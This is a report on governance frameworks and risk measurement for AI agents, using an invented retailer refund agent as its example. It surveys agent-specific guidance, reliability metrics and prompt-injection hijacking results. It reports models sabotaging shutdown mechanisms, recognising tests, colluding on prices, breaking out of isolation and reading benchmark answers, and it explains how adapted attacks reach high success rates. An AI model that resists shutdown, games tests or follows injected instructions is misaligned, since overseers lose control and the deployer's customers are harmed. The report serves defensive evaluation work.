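The larger gaps concern the agent's actions. None of the AI RMF's 72 outcomes mentions permissions, spending limits or the approval of an individual action. The framework has related outcomes, but each leaves the retailer with a decision to make:

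| What an agent needs | Closest outcome in the AI RMF | What the retailer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on action | Document the intended scope of use | Which tools the agent may use, how much it may pay and to which card |
| Checks while running | Monitor the system and be able to switch it off | Which requests the software must block or hold before they take effect |
| Rules for delegation between agents | Make roles clear to individuals and teams | What one agent may ask another to do, and with whose permissions |
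| Evidence to replay a disputed action | Examine accountability risks and track incidents | What to record at each step and how long to keep it |

Delegation is probably the least familiar of these. Suppose the stock agent learns that a kettle has been recalled and asks the refund agent to repay everyone who bought it. The retailer's inventory lists an owner for each agent, but that doesn't determine whether the stock agent may order refunds. Without a rule, the refund agent might treat the request as an instruction from the company and pay thousands of people.

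Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reviewed 24 sources on agents and found a similar gap. Governance frameworks define what should be allowed, and evaluations show whether the results were good, but neither identifies the point in the system where software can stop a particular action or how to prove later that the action complied. They rated the ISO and NIST documents low on control while an agent is running and medium on assurance, meaning evidence that controls worked. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and Koch also wrote the paper discussed above, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

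Evidence from NIST also shows that the frameworks are incomplete. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. None of this evidence shows that organisations using the frameworks have more incidents than others.

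Koch proposes a way to turn a general objective into a rule that software can apply. The deployer fills in seven details. For the objective "refunds must be authorised and traceable", the retailer might write:

- Who acts: the refund agent.
- Action: issue a refund.
- What it affects: the retailer's money and the customer's card.
- Condition: the amount is $200 or less, and the card is the one used for the purchase.
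- Decision: allow if both parts of the condition hold, otherwise send the request to a clerk.
- Evidence: a log entry with the order, the amount, the card check and the result.
- Owner: the head of payments.

Each line requires a choice that the original objective left open. For instance, the retailer has to decide what to do when the original card has expired, because the rule would send every such case to a clerk.

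Some objectives shouldn't become rules that software checks live. Koch and Wellbrock suggest asking four questions about each requirement. Can the software detect the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough to automate? Can the software step in early enough without defeating the task? Can someone reconstruct the evidence afterwards? If the first three answers are yes, the requirement is a candidate for a live check. If any of them is no but the evidence will survive, the organisation should rely on a later audit.

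The original-card rule easily passes the first three questions. A requirement to treat customers fairly doesn't, because nobody can tell from a single refusal whether the agent rejects more valid claims from people who write in poor English. An auditor could find such a pattern in several months of records. A broad objective in a framework therefore doesn't always mean that its drafters avoided the hard part, since people can check some objectives only by looking at many cases together.

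Defenders of the AI RMF also reply that NIST never meant the general text to stand alone. In an early concept paper, open for comment until January 2022, NIST already planned for profiles, which adapt the framework to one kind of system or sector. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, released in July 2024, and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. It lists none for agents, although researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have written one.

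It makes sense for a general framework to leave out payment limits and log formats, because fixed ones would suit few organisations and soon be out of date. But a retailer that adopts the general framework can't assume its agent is covered. Even if a profile requires a check on every refund, someone at the retailer still has to build that check into the payment software and test that the agent can't get around it.

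## What do the frameworks written for agents add?

By early 2026 governments and researchers were publishing guidance written for agents. Unlike the general frameworks, this guidance covers which tools an agent may use, when it must wait for a person, how to stop it and how to undo what it did. Singapore's government and researchers at UC Berkeley wrote broad frameworks, the cyber security agencies of five countries wrote security advice, and NIST started a programme to develop standards. None of this creates a legal duty. A retailer could use the guidance to argue either for or against letting an agent pay refunds.

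### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

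IMDA divides its advice into four "dimensions". The first is to assess and bound the risks upfront, which means choosing a suitable task and setting limits before anyone builds the system. One method IMDA recommends is taint tracing, which maps every route untrusted material could take through the system. For the refund agent, the map would start with customers' emails and attachments and show that their contents can influence the payment tool. IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and no more access than the person it acts for. An agent helping a customer could then open only her orders, whatever her email asked for.

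The second dimension is to make humans meaningfully accountable. The retailer would divide responsibilities among executives, product teams, security staff and the people who use the agent, and specify each supplier's duties in its contracts. It would also decide which actions need a person's approval. IMDA suggests auditing the approvers too, for instance by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how long they take. These records could reveal a clerk who approves every refund within two seconds, probably without reading the requests.

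The third dimension covers technical controls, testing and monitoring. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to limits written into the agent's instructions. For example, a fraudster's email might override the retailer's instruction never to pay more than $200, but the agent still couldn't pay more if the payment software rejected larger amounts. IMDA also recommends launching agents gradually, for example to experienced users first or in lower-risk internal systems.

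A security team would be most likely to overlook the fourth dimension, end-user responsibility. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Staff need training, partly because they may lose basic skills once agents take over entry-level work. If the retailer switches its agent off after a fraud, clerks who haven't judged a claim for a year may have to handle 10,000 requests a month, and may do so slowly or badly.

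IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The main addition is a discussion of what happens when several agents interact. In one example, which could come from the retailer, a support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent does its job, but the company breaks its promise to the customer. In another example, pricing agents at competing companies observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. The update also recommends deciding in advance which changes to a system require a review, because a small change to one agent can affect others.

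IMDA acknowledges that authorisation remains an unsolved problem. Most authorisation systems give fixed permissions to a single identifiable user, so they work poorly for an agent that serves many people with different rights, or one that creates other agents to do parts of its work.

### Two case studies from the update

Version 1.5 also adds case studies from companies. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The company first scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve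 the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The retailer could use the same method to sort refund requests instead of giving its agent the same freedom for everything. But it should be careful about copying Dayos's categories. Dayos treats password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, yet resetting a password again doesn't undo what a thief read or sent in the meantime. The Instagram breach described earlier happened through password resets. Dayos's agent serves the company's own staff, so fewer strangers can reach it. A retailer that automated resets for customers would be taking a much larger risk.

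The case study reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rate. The company also has a commercial interest in the framework. Dayos' *Singapore IMDA Defines What Qualifies as Agentic AI* (2026), a press release, calls the framework a public procurement checklist and says the company's product can be audited against it. The title is wrong, since IMDA states there is no consensus on what defines an agent.

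The other case is closer to the refund agent because it involves payments. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll:

1. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer.
2. Salaries and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the agent can't read. The agent works with reference codes instead.
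3. The protected environment checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.
4. It records each step, including blocked attempts, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

A refund agent could similarly request a payment to "the card used for this order" without ever receiving the card number. The spending ceiling would be harder to apply to refunds than to payroll. A company knows roughly what its payroll will cost, but refunds jump after Christmas, and a ceiling high enough for January would allow a lot of fraud in June. The credential also wouldn't catch a false claim that fell within its limits. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, and the case study describes how the safeguards work but reports no tests of them.

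### Berkeley's profile

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues kept the functions of NIST's AI RMF and added what they thought agents required. The profile has no legal force. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), it gives separate responsibilities to model developers, vendors, companies that buy agents, and users.

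The profile ranks autonomy from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions. A single level may not describe the refund agent well, because it could pay a $60 refund unaided but need a clerk's approval for a $1,500 refund.

Other requirements are more specific than those in the AI RMF:

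- An agent should shut down automatically if it reaches systems or data outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold. The shutdown can be partial, so the retailer could withdraw the payment tool and let the agent keep answering questions.
- People need a manual way to stop the agent, along with safeguards that prevent it from getting around a shutdown. They should investigate the cause before they restart it.
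- Buyers should put safeguards specific to agents into their contracts and require vendors to disclose an agent's level of autonomy.
- Evaluators should compare a group of agents with single agents doing parts of the same task, and with people where possible. They should repeat the tests under time pressure and with parts of the system failing.
- Logs should contain only what safety, security and accountability require. Organisations should encrypt them and set a maximum time for keeping them.
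- A person should approve any communication with the outside world.

The last requirement would be expensive for the retailer, whose agent emails every customer. If a clerk spent one minute checking each of 10,000 emails a month (an invented figure), the work would take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. The researchers included this rule to limit misinformation. The retailer could reasonably address that concern by using fixed wording for routine emails and having a person approve the rest.

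The profile differs from the general frameworks mainly in treating the agent as something that might act against its own safeguards. Where people can't see an agent's reasoning well enough, the researchers recommend handling it as untrusted by confining it to a closed environment, monitoring it closely and preventing it from having unmonitored effects outside. They cite evidence that some advanced models resist shutdown and recognise when someone is testing them, but they don't assume that agents are malicious.

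A retailer could not carry out much of the profile, such as removing weapons information from a model's training data. The researchers acknowledge that many methods for measuring these risks are immature, and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI. A small company would have to choose which parts to use, and the sections on contracts, permissions and shutdown would probably be the most useful.

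### The cyber agencies' recommendations

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies wrote their May 2026 guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It contains the five risk categories described earlier and more than 100 recommended practices, grouped under designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The agencies state who needs each group most. A retailer that buys its agent can concentrate on deployment and operation, and use the design and development practices as questions for its supplier. The agencies don't rank the practices, so the retailer must still decide which to adopt first.

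The agencies suggest that, before deploying an agent, organisations consider other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. They also want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security programme instead of starting a separate one. The retailer's security team already knows how to issue credentials, watch for intrusions and respond to them, and securing an agent requires all three.

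Several recommendations aim to stop agents from controlling their own safeguards. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and any request to delete a log should need a person's approval. Monitoring systems should compare an agent's reports with independent records. Organisations should expand an agent's access in stages and reduce it after failures.

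The agencies advise that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and therefore plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This is the guidance's most useful general rule because it makes clear that deployers should give up efficiency when it conflicts with the other goals.

For the retailer, reversibility could mean holding approved refunds overnight before paying them. In the earlier invented example, a fraudster collected 300 refunds of $2,000 each before anyone noticed. With an overnight hold, a clerk who found dozens of similarly worded $2,000 claims could cancel them the next morning. Honest customers would wait a day longer. Containment could mean paying refunds from a separate account that holds only enough for a few days' refunds. Staff would have to keep topping it up, but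 no fraud could take more than the balance.

The guidance is less clear about high-stakes work. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet they also recommend that high-stakes actions get approval from several agents and a person. They may expect organisations to use agents for riskier work than advised, since they note that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. Approval by several agents adds little protection if they all run on the same model.

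### NIST's standards initiative

NIST's programme is at an earlier stage. It began on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, leads the work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other partners such as the National Science Foundation.

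NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three pillars:

- Standards: NIST will write voluntary guidelines to inform standards led by industry, and promote US leadership in international standards bodies.
- Protocols: NIST will look for barriers to shared protocols, the common formats through which agents and tools from different companies communicate. The National Science Foundation will fund work on open-source versions and their security.
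- Research: NIST will study how agents can prove their identity and authority, and will develop security evaluations.

The research on identity could matter a great deal to the retailer. If a customer's own agent asks for a refund, the retailer needs to know whom the agent represents and whether that person authorised the request. The retailer can't solve this alone, because customers' agents will come from many companies.

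So far the initiative has asked deployers only for comments. In February NIST was seeking responses on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions from April on what stops particular sectors from adopting AI.

Since then NIST has released the draft classification of attacks described earlier, but as of 20 October it had not drafted its control overlays for agents. US guidance on incidents involving agents also appeared in October. Interoperability, the ability of different companies' agents to work together, is a goal in the February launch documents. Some deployers may be waiting for a NIST profile on it, but those documents don't commit NIST to writing one, and NIST's list of AI RMF profiles doesn't include one.

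The initiative also has a different purpose from the cyber agencies' guidance. NIST wants businesses to adopt agents widely and with confidence, and names US technological dominance as an aim. Less than three months later, two other US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, co-wrote the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, so an American retailer could cite its own government to support either rapid or cautious adoption.

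| | IMDA framework | Berkeley profile | Cyber agencies' guidance | NIST initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Organisations that deploy agents | Developers, vendors, buyers and users | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Industry, protocol developers and standards bodies |
| Legal force | Voluntary | None | Advisory | None; plans voluntary guidelines |
| Autonomy limits | Set for each use, by software where possible | Six levels, with extra duties for the top two | Low-risk tasks only; access grows in stages | None set |
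| Testing | Whole workflows, repeatedly, in realistic conditions | Comparison with single agents and people; tests under failure | Simulated attacks and attempts to bypass safeguards | Security evaluations in development |
| Monitoring | Alerts with a planned response to each | Real-time alerts and automatic shutdown | Independent checks of agents' reports against logs | None set |
| Multi-agent risk | Test agents together; limit shared memory | Test agents together; limit what they can share | Separate agents and verify their messages | Research on secure interactions |

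### Can an agent weaken its own safeguards?

The Berkeley researchers warn that agents may undermine oversight. *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, an article on Stanford Law School's website, argues that the researchers' safeguards still depend on agents not interfering with that oversight.

The article starts with the checkpoints the profile recommends, where a person steps in after an agent has worked unsupervised for a certain time or made a certain number of calls to other software. The harmful action may already have happened by then. In the earlier example, the refund agent makes eight calls per successful request, so a checkpoint after 20 calls would come after the first two payments.

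The article's next criticism concerns shutdown. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. According to the article, an agent could do this without any wish to survive, simply because being switched off would stop it from completing its task. An agent may also have given work and access keys to other agents, which carry on after it stops. The article's final criticism is that permissions set before launch may not suit an agent that later chooses tools and delegates work in ways nobody foresaw.

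The criticism of the checkpoints is sound, but the article overstates how much the profile relies on them. According to PPC Land, the researchers also recommend checking an agent's plans before it acts and putting protective layers outside the model, and they explicitly call for safeguards against agents circumventing shutdown. They say little about how to build these measures, so the article's complaint about missing detail is fairer than its claim about the underlying assumption.

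The article also goes too far when it argues that agents don't work in separate steps where a checkpoint would fit. An agent's request to use a tool goes to ordinary software, which can hold the request before anything happens. The article's own remedy, a person's approval before sensitive actions, works only because the software can do this.

Whether an agent can weaken a safeguard depends mostly on where the safeguard runs. If the payment software enforces the $200 cap, it will reject a $2,000 request however many times the agent submits it. The agent could change the cap only if someone had given it access to the software's settings. The cyber agencies' rules on privileges and logs apply the same principle.

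Some safeguards can still fail. A clerk who relies on the agent's summary to approve refunds can approve a bad payment if the summary is wrong. The approval screen should therefore take the amount, the card and the order history directly from the retailer's records. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face.

The article's point about delegation is the hardest to answer. A refund agent that can't create other agents or issue keys poses little danger of this kind, but a coding agent that can do both may leave work running after someone stops it. Its deployer therefore needs a list of every key and a way to cancel them all at once. The article recommends the author's own catalogue of 48 controls, which includes measures for this, but offers no evidence that they work better in practice.

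### Are frameworks and technical practice converging?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives some reason to think that governance frameworks and technical practice are converging. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced it after an international meeting on AI safety in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. For each, it describes the governance context in places such as the US, China, Singapore and the EU, alongside technical practices from industry.

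IMDA, the Berkeley researchers and the cyber agencies all recommend minimal access, identifiable agents, detailed logs and human approval for the riskiest actions. Some companies have built these ideas into working systems. Terminal 3's payroll credential uses software to limit access and spending. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, can read files without asking but by default needs approval to edit them or run commands.

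This agreement is weaker evidence because the documents have common sources. IMDA based its guidance on practices it collected from companies, so it is unsurprising that the guidance matches what companies do. IMDA staff also helped to steer and write the Consensus. In addition, companies that volunteer a case study are likely to be more careful than most.

The popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat apps, suggests that many people will adopt a useful agent long before it meets the principles. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. According to IMDA, OpenClaw launched with limited security controls and its default settings are permissive. IMDA advises against using it unmodified in critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data or financial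 transactions.

Bengio and colleagues describe governance mechanisms for agents as only beginning to emerge. They find that some principles are well established, while others, especially for multi-agent systems and agent supply chains, are still being researched. They also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which implies that the larger problem is often that organisations don't do what experts recommend.

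The frameworks also differ on how much risk is acceptable. IMDA leaves that judgement to each organisation, while the Australian Signals Directorate's advice would probably rule out the refund agent for now.

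## How can a deployer measure an agent's risk?

Whether a retailer follows Singapore's advice or Australia's, it has to find out how often its agent goes wrong. It should separately measure capability (whether the agent can do the task at all), reliability (whether it does the task correctly every time) and security (whether it still does so when someone tries to make it fail).

If the refund agent correctly repays a customer for a broken kettle in a sales demonstration, that shows it is capable. If the retailer repeats the request ten times and the agent refuses twice, it is capable but unreliable. If it gets all ten right and then pays a fraudster who hid an instruction in an attachment, it is reliable but insecure.

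Developers usually report an agent's average success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers, which mostly measures capability. Security tests cover only part of the remaining risk, because agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a filing to NIST, describes agents that behave inconsistently from run to run, break when the input changes slightly and can't predict when they are likely to fail.

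### The dimensions of reliability

The same Princeton group developed a way to measure these failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money when it repeats a task.
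- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are. This covers ordinary use only, not attacks.

The most important consistency metric measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and an even split scores 0. Five failures also score 1, because a deployer can plan around a task that the agent always gets wrong. The score therefore means little without the success rate. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least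 accurate of 15 agents succeeded 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than ten of the others. Older summaries of the research show lower consistency because an error in the original formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a breach and the average severity of those breaches, where each breach is rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A high score can hide frequent breaches. One agent in the tracker scored 0.97 despite breaking a rule on 6% of tasks. At that rate, the refund agent would break a rule on 600 requests a month. A retailer should ask for the frequency and severity separately, since one serious breach affects the score as much as four minor ones.

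### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service work. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and takes actions such as issuing refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults into a fifth of tool calls and changed the format of data. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished.

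Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. An agent's results on one kind of work were also a poor guide to its results on another. For example, Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other.

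Most agents performed well despite broken tools and unfamiliar formats. Some did noticeably worse when the researchers changed only the wording of the instructions, though on τ-bench most of the leading models lost little accuracy.

Wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common rule violation on τ-bench, although recent models broke fewer rules overall. Most models' confidence ratings on the same benchmark gave no indication of which tasks they had got right, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A retailer that plans to send the agent's low-confidence cases to a clerk should first use past requests to check that the agent makes more mistakes when its confidence is low.

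These results come from one software setup per benchmark, and an older model, GPT-4o, judged the safety breaches. Earlier research also found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26. Agents doing GAIA tasks could open a folder that contained the answers, and some went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team has since closed these loopholes. Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that choices in a benchmark's design can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. A retailer can use public benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but it should test its chosen agent on the retailer's own past requests.

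### How small error rates add up

An agent that is reliable at each step can still often fail at a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds only about 61% of the time.

| Success per step | 8 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 95% | 82% |
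| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

In the invented example used earlier, the refund agent makes eight tool calls on each successful request. For the agent to fail on no more than one request in 200, each call would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time, or fail no more than about once in 1,600 calls.

Steps are often not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk of failure. It overestimates the risk if the agent can recover, for instance by repeating a lookup that returned an error. It also overestimates the risk if errors cluster, because one misread order may spoil five later steps on the same request and leave other requests untouched. If the agent does worse as a task gets longer, a per-step rate taken from short tasks will underestimate the risk of long ones.

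Similar arithmetic applies when an agent repeats a whole task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, which for the same agent is more than 99.99%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try eight drafts and keep the best, but the retailer needs pass^k because it can't take back bad refunds.

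Failures may not be independent here either. Suppose the agent always handles 90% of request types correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong. Its success rate is still 90%, but its pass^8, averaged over all types, is 90% instead of 43%. The retailer could identify the difficult types and give them to a clerk, which it couldn't do if the failures were random. Repeated runs of the same request are worth paying for because they help distinguish these two cases.

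### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure?

Suppose the retailer replays 300 past requests with payments switched off, and the agent makes no unauthorised refunds. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 requests would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But at 10,000 requests a month, a 1% rate would still mean 100 unauthorised refunds a month.

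More generally, after n clean tests the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate r, which gives roughly 3/n when r is small. The retailer would need about 30,000 clean tests, or three months' worth of requests, to rule out more than one unauthorised refund a month (a rate of one in 10,000). If a person took two minutes (an invented figure) to check each result, checking them all would take 1,000 hours. A single failure among the 30,000 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 unauthorised refunds a month.

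The rule also applies to public benchmarks. An agent that broke no rules on any of τ-bench's 26 usable tasks could still break them on about 11% of similar tasks.

The calculation holds only if the tests are a random sample of the requests the agent will get in live use, and if the checker detects every failure. Running the same 30 requests ten times each doesn't count as 300 tests, because the agent may handle those 30 well and others badly. Requests from June may not represent those in January, when customers return Christmas presents.

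Few deployers will run 30,000 tests for every serious failure they can think of. Where possible, it takes less work to have ordinary software block the action. For example, the payment system can reject any card except the original one. Such a rule gives the same result every time, so it needs far fewer tests.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

A fraudster tries many wordings, keeps one that works and uses it again, so fraudsters' requests aren't a random sample. Suppose one wording in a million makes the agent pay a false claim. The retailer would probably find no failures in 30,000 tests, and the calculation would give less than one bad refund a month. But a fraudster who found that wording could succeed almost every time.

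*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that no attack succeeded in a commissioned test of Anthropic's Claude Code, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. It also reports that a researcher's purpose-built attack then worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample. If the 720 test runs had been a random sample of future attacks, they would have put the success rate below about 0.4%.

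NIST's AI centre, CAISI, measured the same effect under more controlled conditions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, describes its tests of hijacking, a type of indirect prompt injection. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI tested it in AgentDojo, a public framework with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task from its user and encountered data containing an instruction to do something harmful. The attack counted as successful if the agent followed that instruction.

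1. CAISI first ran the attacks that came with AgentDojo. The strongest succeeded 11% of the time.
2. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model, using a random selection of the office tasks.
3. They tried the new attacks on office tasks that they hadn't used during development, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was built on. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time.
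4. They ran the same attacks in the travel, chat and banking settings, where the attacks also worked. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the system they are attacking.

The model was the same throughout. A deployer that saw only the 11% would have learned how well the model resisted old attacks.

CAISI also looked separately at five tasks that attackers might make an agent do, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but far more often on some tasks than others. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was easy and dangerous. The refund agent's results need the same breakdown, because an attack that makes it send a harmless email matters much less than one that makes it pay a stranger.

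When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The 80% rate suggests that the agent consistently resisted some harmful tasks, so repetition helped the attacker much more on some tasks than on others.

### Attack rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes detailed attack rates in its system cards, which describe a model's tests. VentureBeat reported the February figures for Claude Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Digital Applied (2026) covers the June card for Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The rates below are for attacks without additional safeguards, though Digital Applied doesn't say whether the coding tests used any.

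| Model | Type of work | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, in a restricted environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a web browser | 80.4% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Mythos Preview | Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.43% on one attempt | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
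| Mythos Preview | Using a web browser | 0.68% (1 of 148) | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Newer models resist these attacks much better. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But a model can be secure in one kind of work and easy to attack in another, as Opus 4.6 was, so a rate measured in coding doesn't reliably predict the risk for an agent that reads customers' emails. Security also varies between developers. CAISI found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable than leading US models.

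A low success rate on a single attempt can also mislead, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.43% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 58% of the time. The real figure could be lower if the model consistently resists some attacks, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. With safeguards switched on, none of the 148 browser attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%, and attacks designed to beat the safeguards could succeed more often.

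All the rates in the table come from the company that sells the models, and they go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version on 9 November, so the retailer should look for the rates for the version it will run.

The deployer should then pay people to attack its own agent, which should run with its real instructions and tools but simulated payments. The testers need time to adapt their attacks, and their report should give the number of attempts, the hours they spent, what they knew about the system and how often their best attack worked for each harmful result. Finding nothing in three weeks is a very different result from finding nothing in two hours, though both would appear in a summary as 0%.

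### Turning the measurements into a report

A retailer could easily end up with dozens of figures and no clear conclusion. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard report for each agent an organisation deploys. Hsu formerly led the OCC, a US bank supervisor. The proposal is written for finance, but Hsu and colleagues think other sectors could adapt it.

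The report makes one claim that tests can disprove: that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary has four parts. For the refund agent, they might read as follows (the details are invented):

- Autonomy: the agent pays refunds of up to $200 alone and waits for a clerk above that.
- Setting: requests in English about orders from the retailer's own website.
- Actions: it may read orders, email the customer and pay refunds. It may not change customer records or pass its access to another agent.
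- Controls: the payment cap, the check on the original card and a log that the agent can't edit.

The retailer can derive tests from each part. It could send the agent a warranty question, which is outside the agent's setting, and check whether the agent hands it to a person. It could also ask the agent to change a customer's address and confirm that the software refuses. Hsu and colleagues also call for tests with failing tools, outdated data, conflicting instructions and people who respond late.

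They recommend the Princeton metrics for repeated runs, but they keep the results separate instead of combining them into a score. The report also has "floors", minimum results that the organisation sets before testing. If the agent misses a safety floor, the organisation can't issue the report, however good the agent's average is. A sensible floor for the refund agent would be that no test ends in a payment to a different card. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent should meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from a pilot to live use.

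The report shows whether each entry came from a measurement, the system's settings, a document or a named person's word, or has no source. This is probably the easiest idea to copy. If company policy limits the agent to reading customer records but its credential also allows changes, the report has to show the conflict.

Evidence about an agent's risk falls into three levels. At Level 1 the organisation describes the agent without testing it. At Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the report takes the lowest. If an outside firm tested the refund agent's controls but the retailer only described the agent's setting, the whole report would be at Level 1. Organisations can also have an agent tested in a shared environment to compare it with other agents, but that environment will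 differ from the one where the agent works.

A report expires after a fixed period, which is one month in the draft's examples. It expires sooner if one of the important changes it lists occurs, such as a new model, a new tool or the removal of a control.

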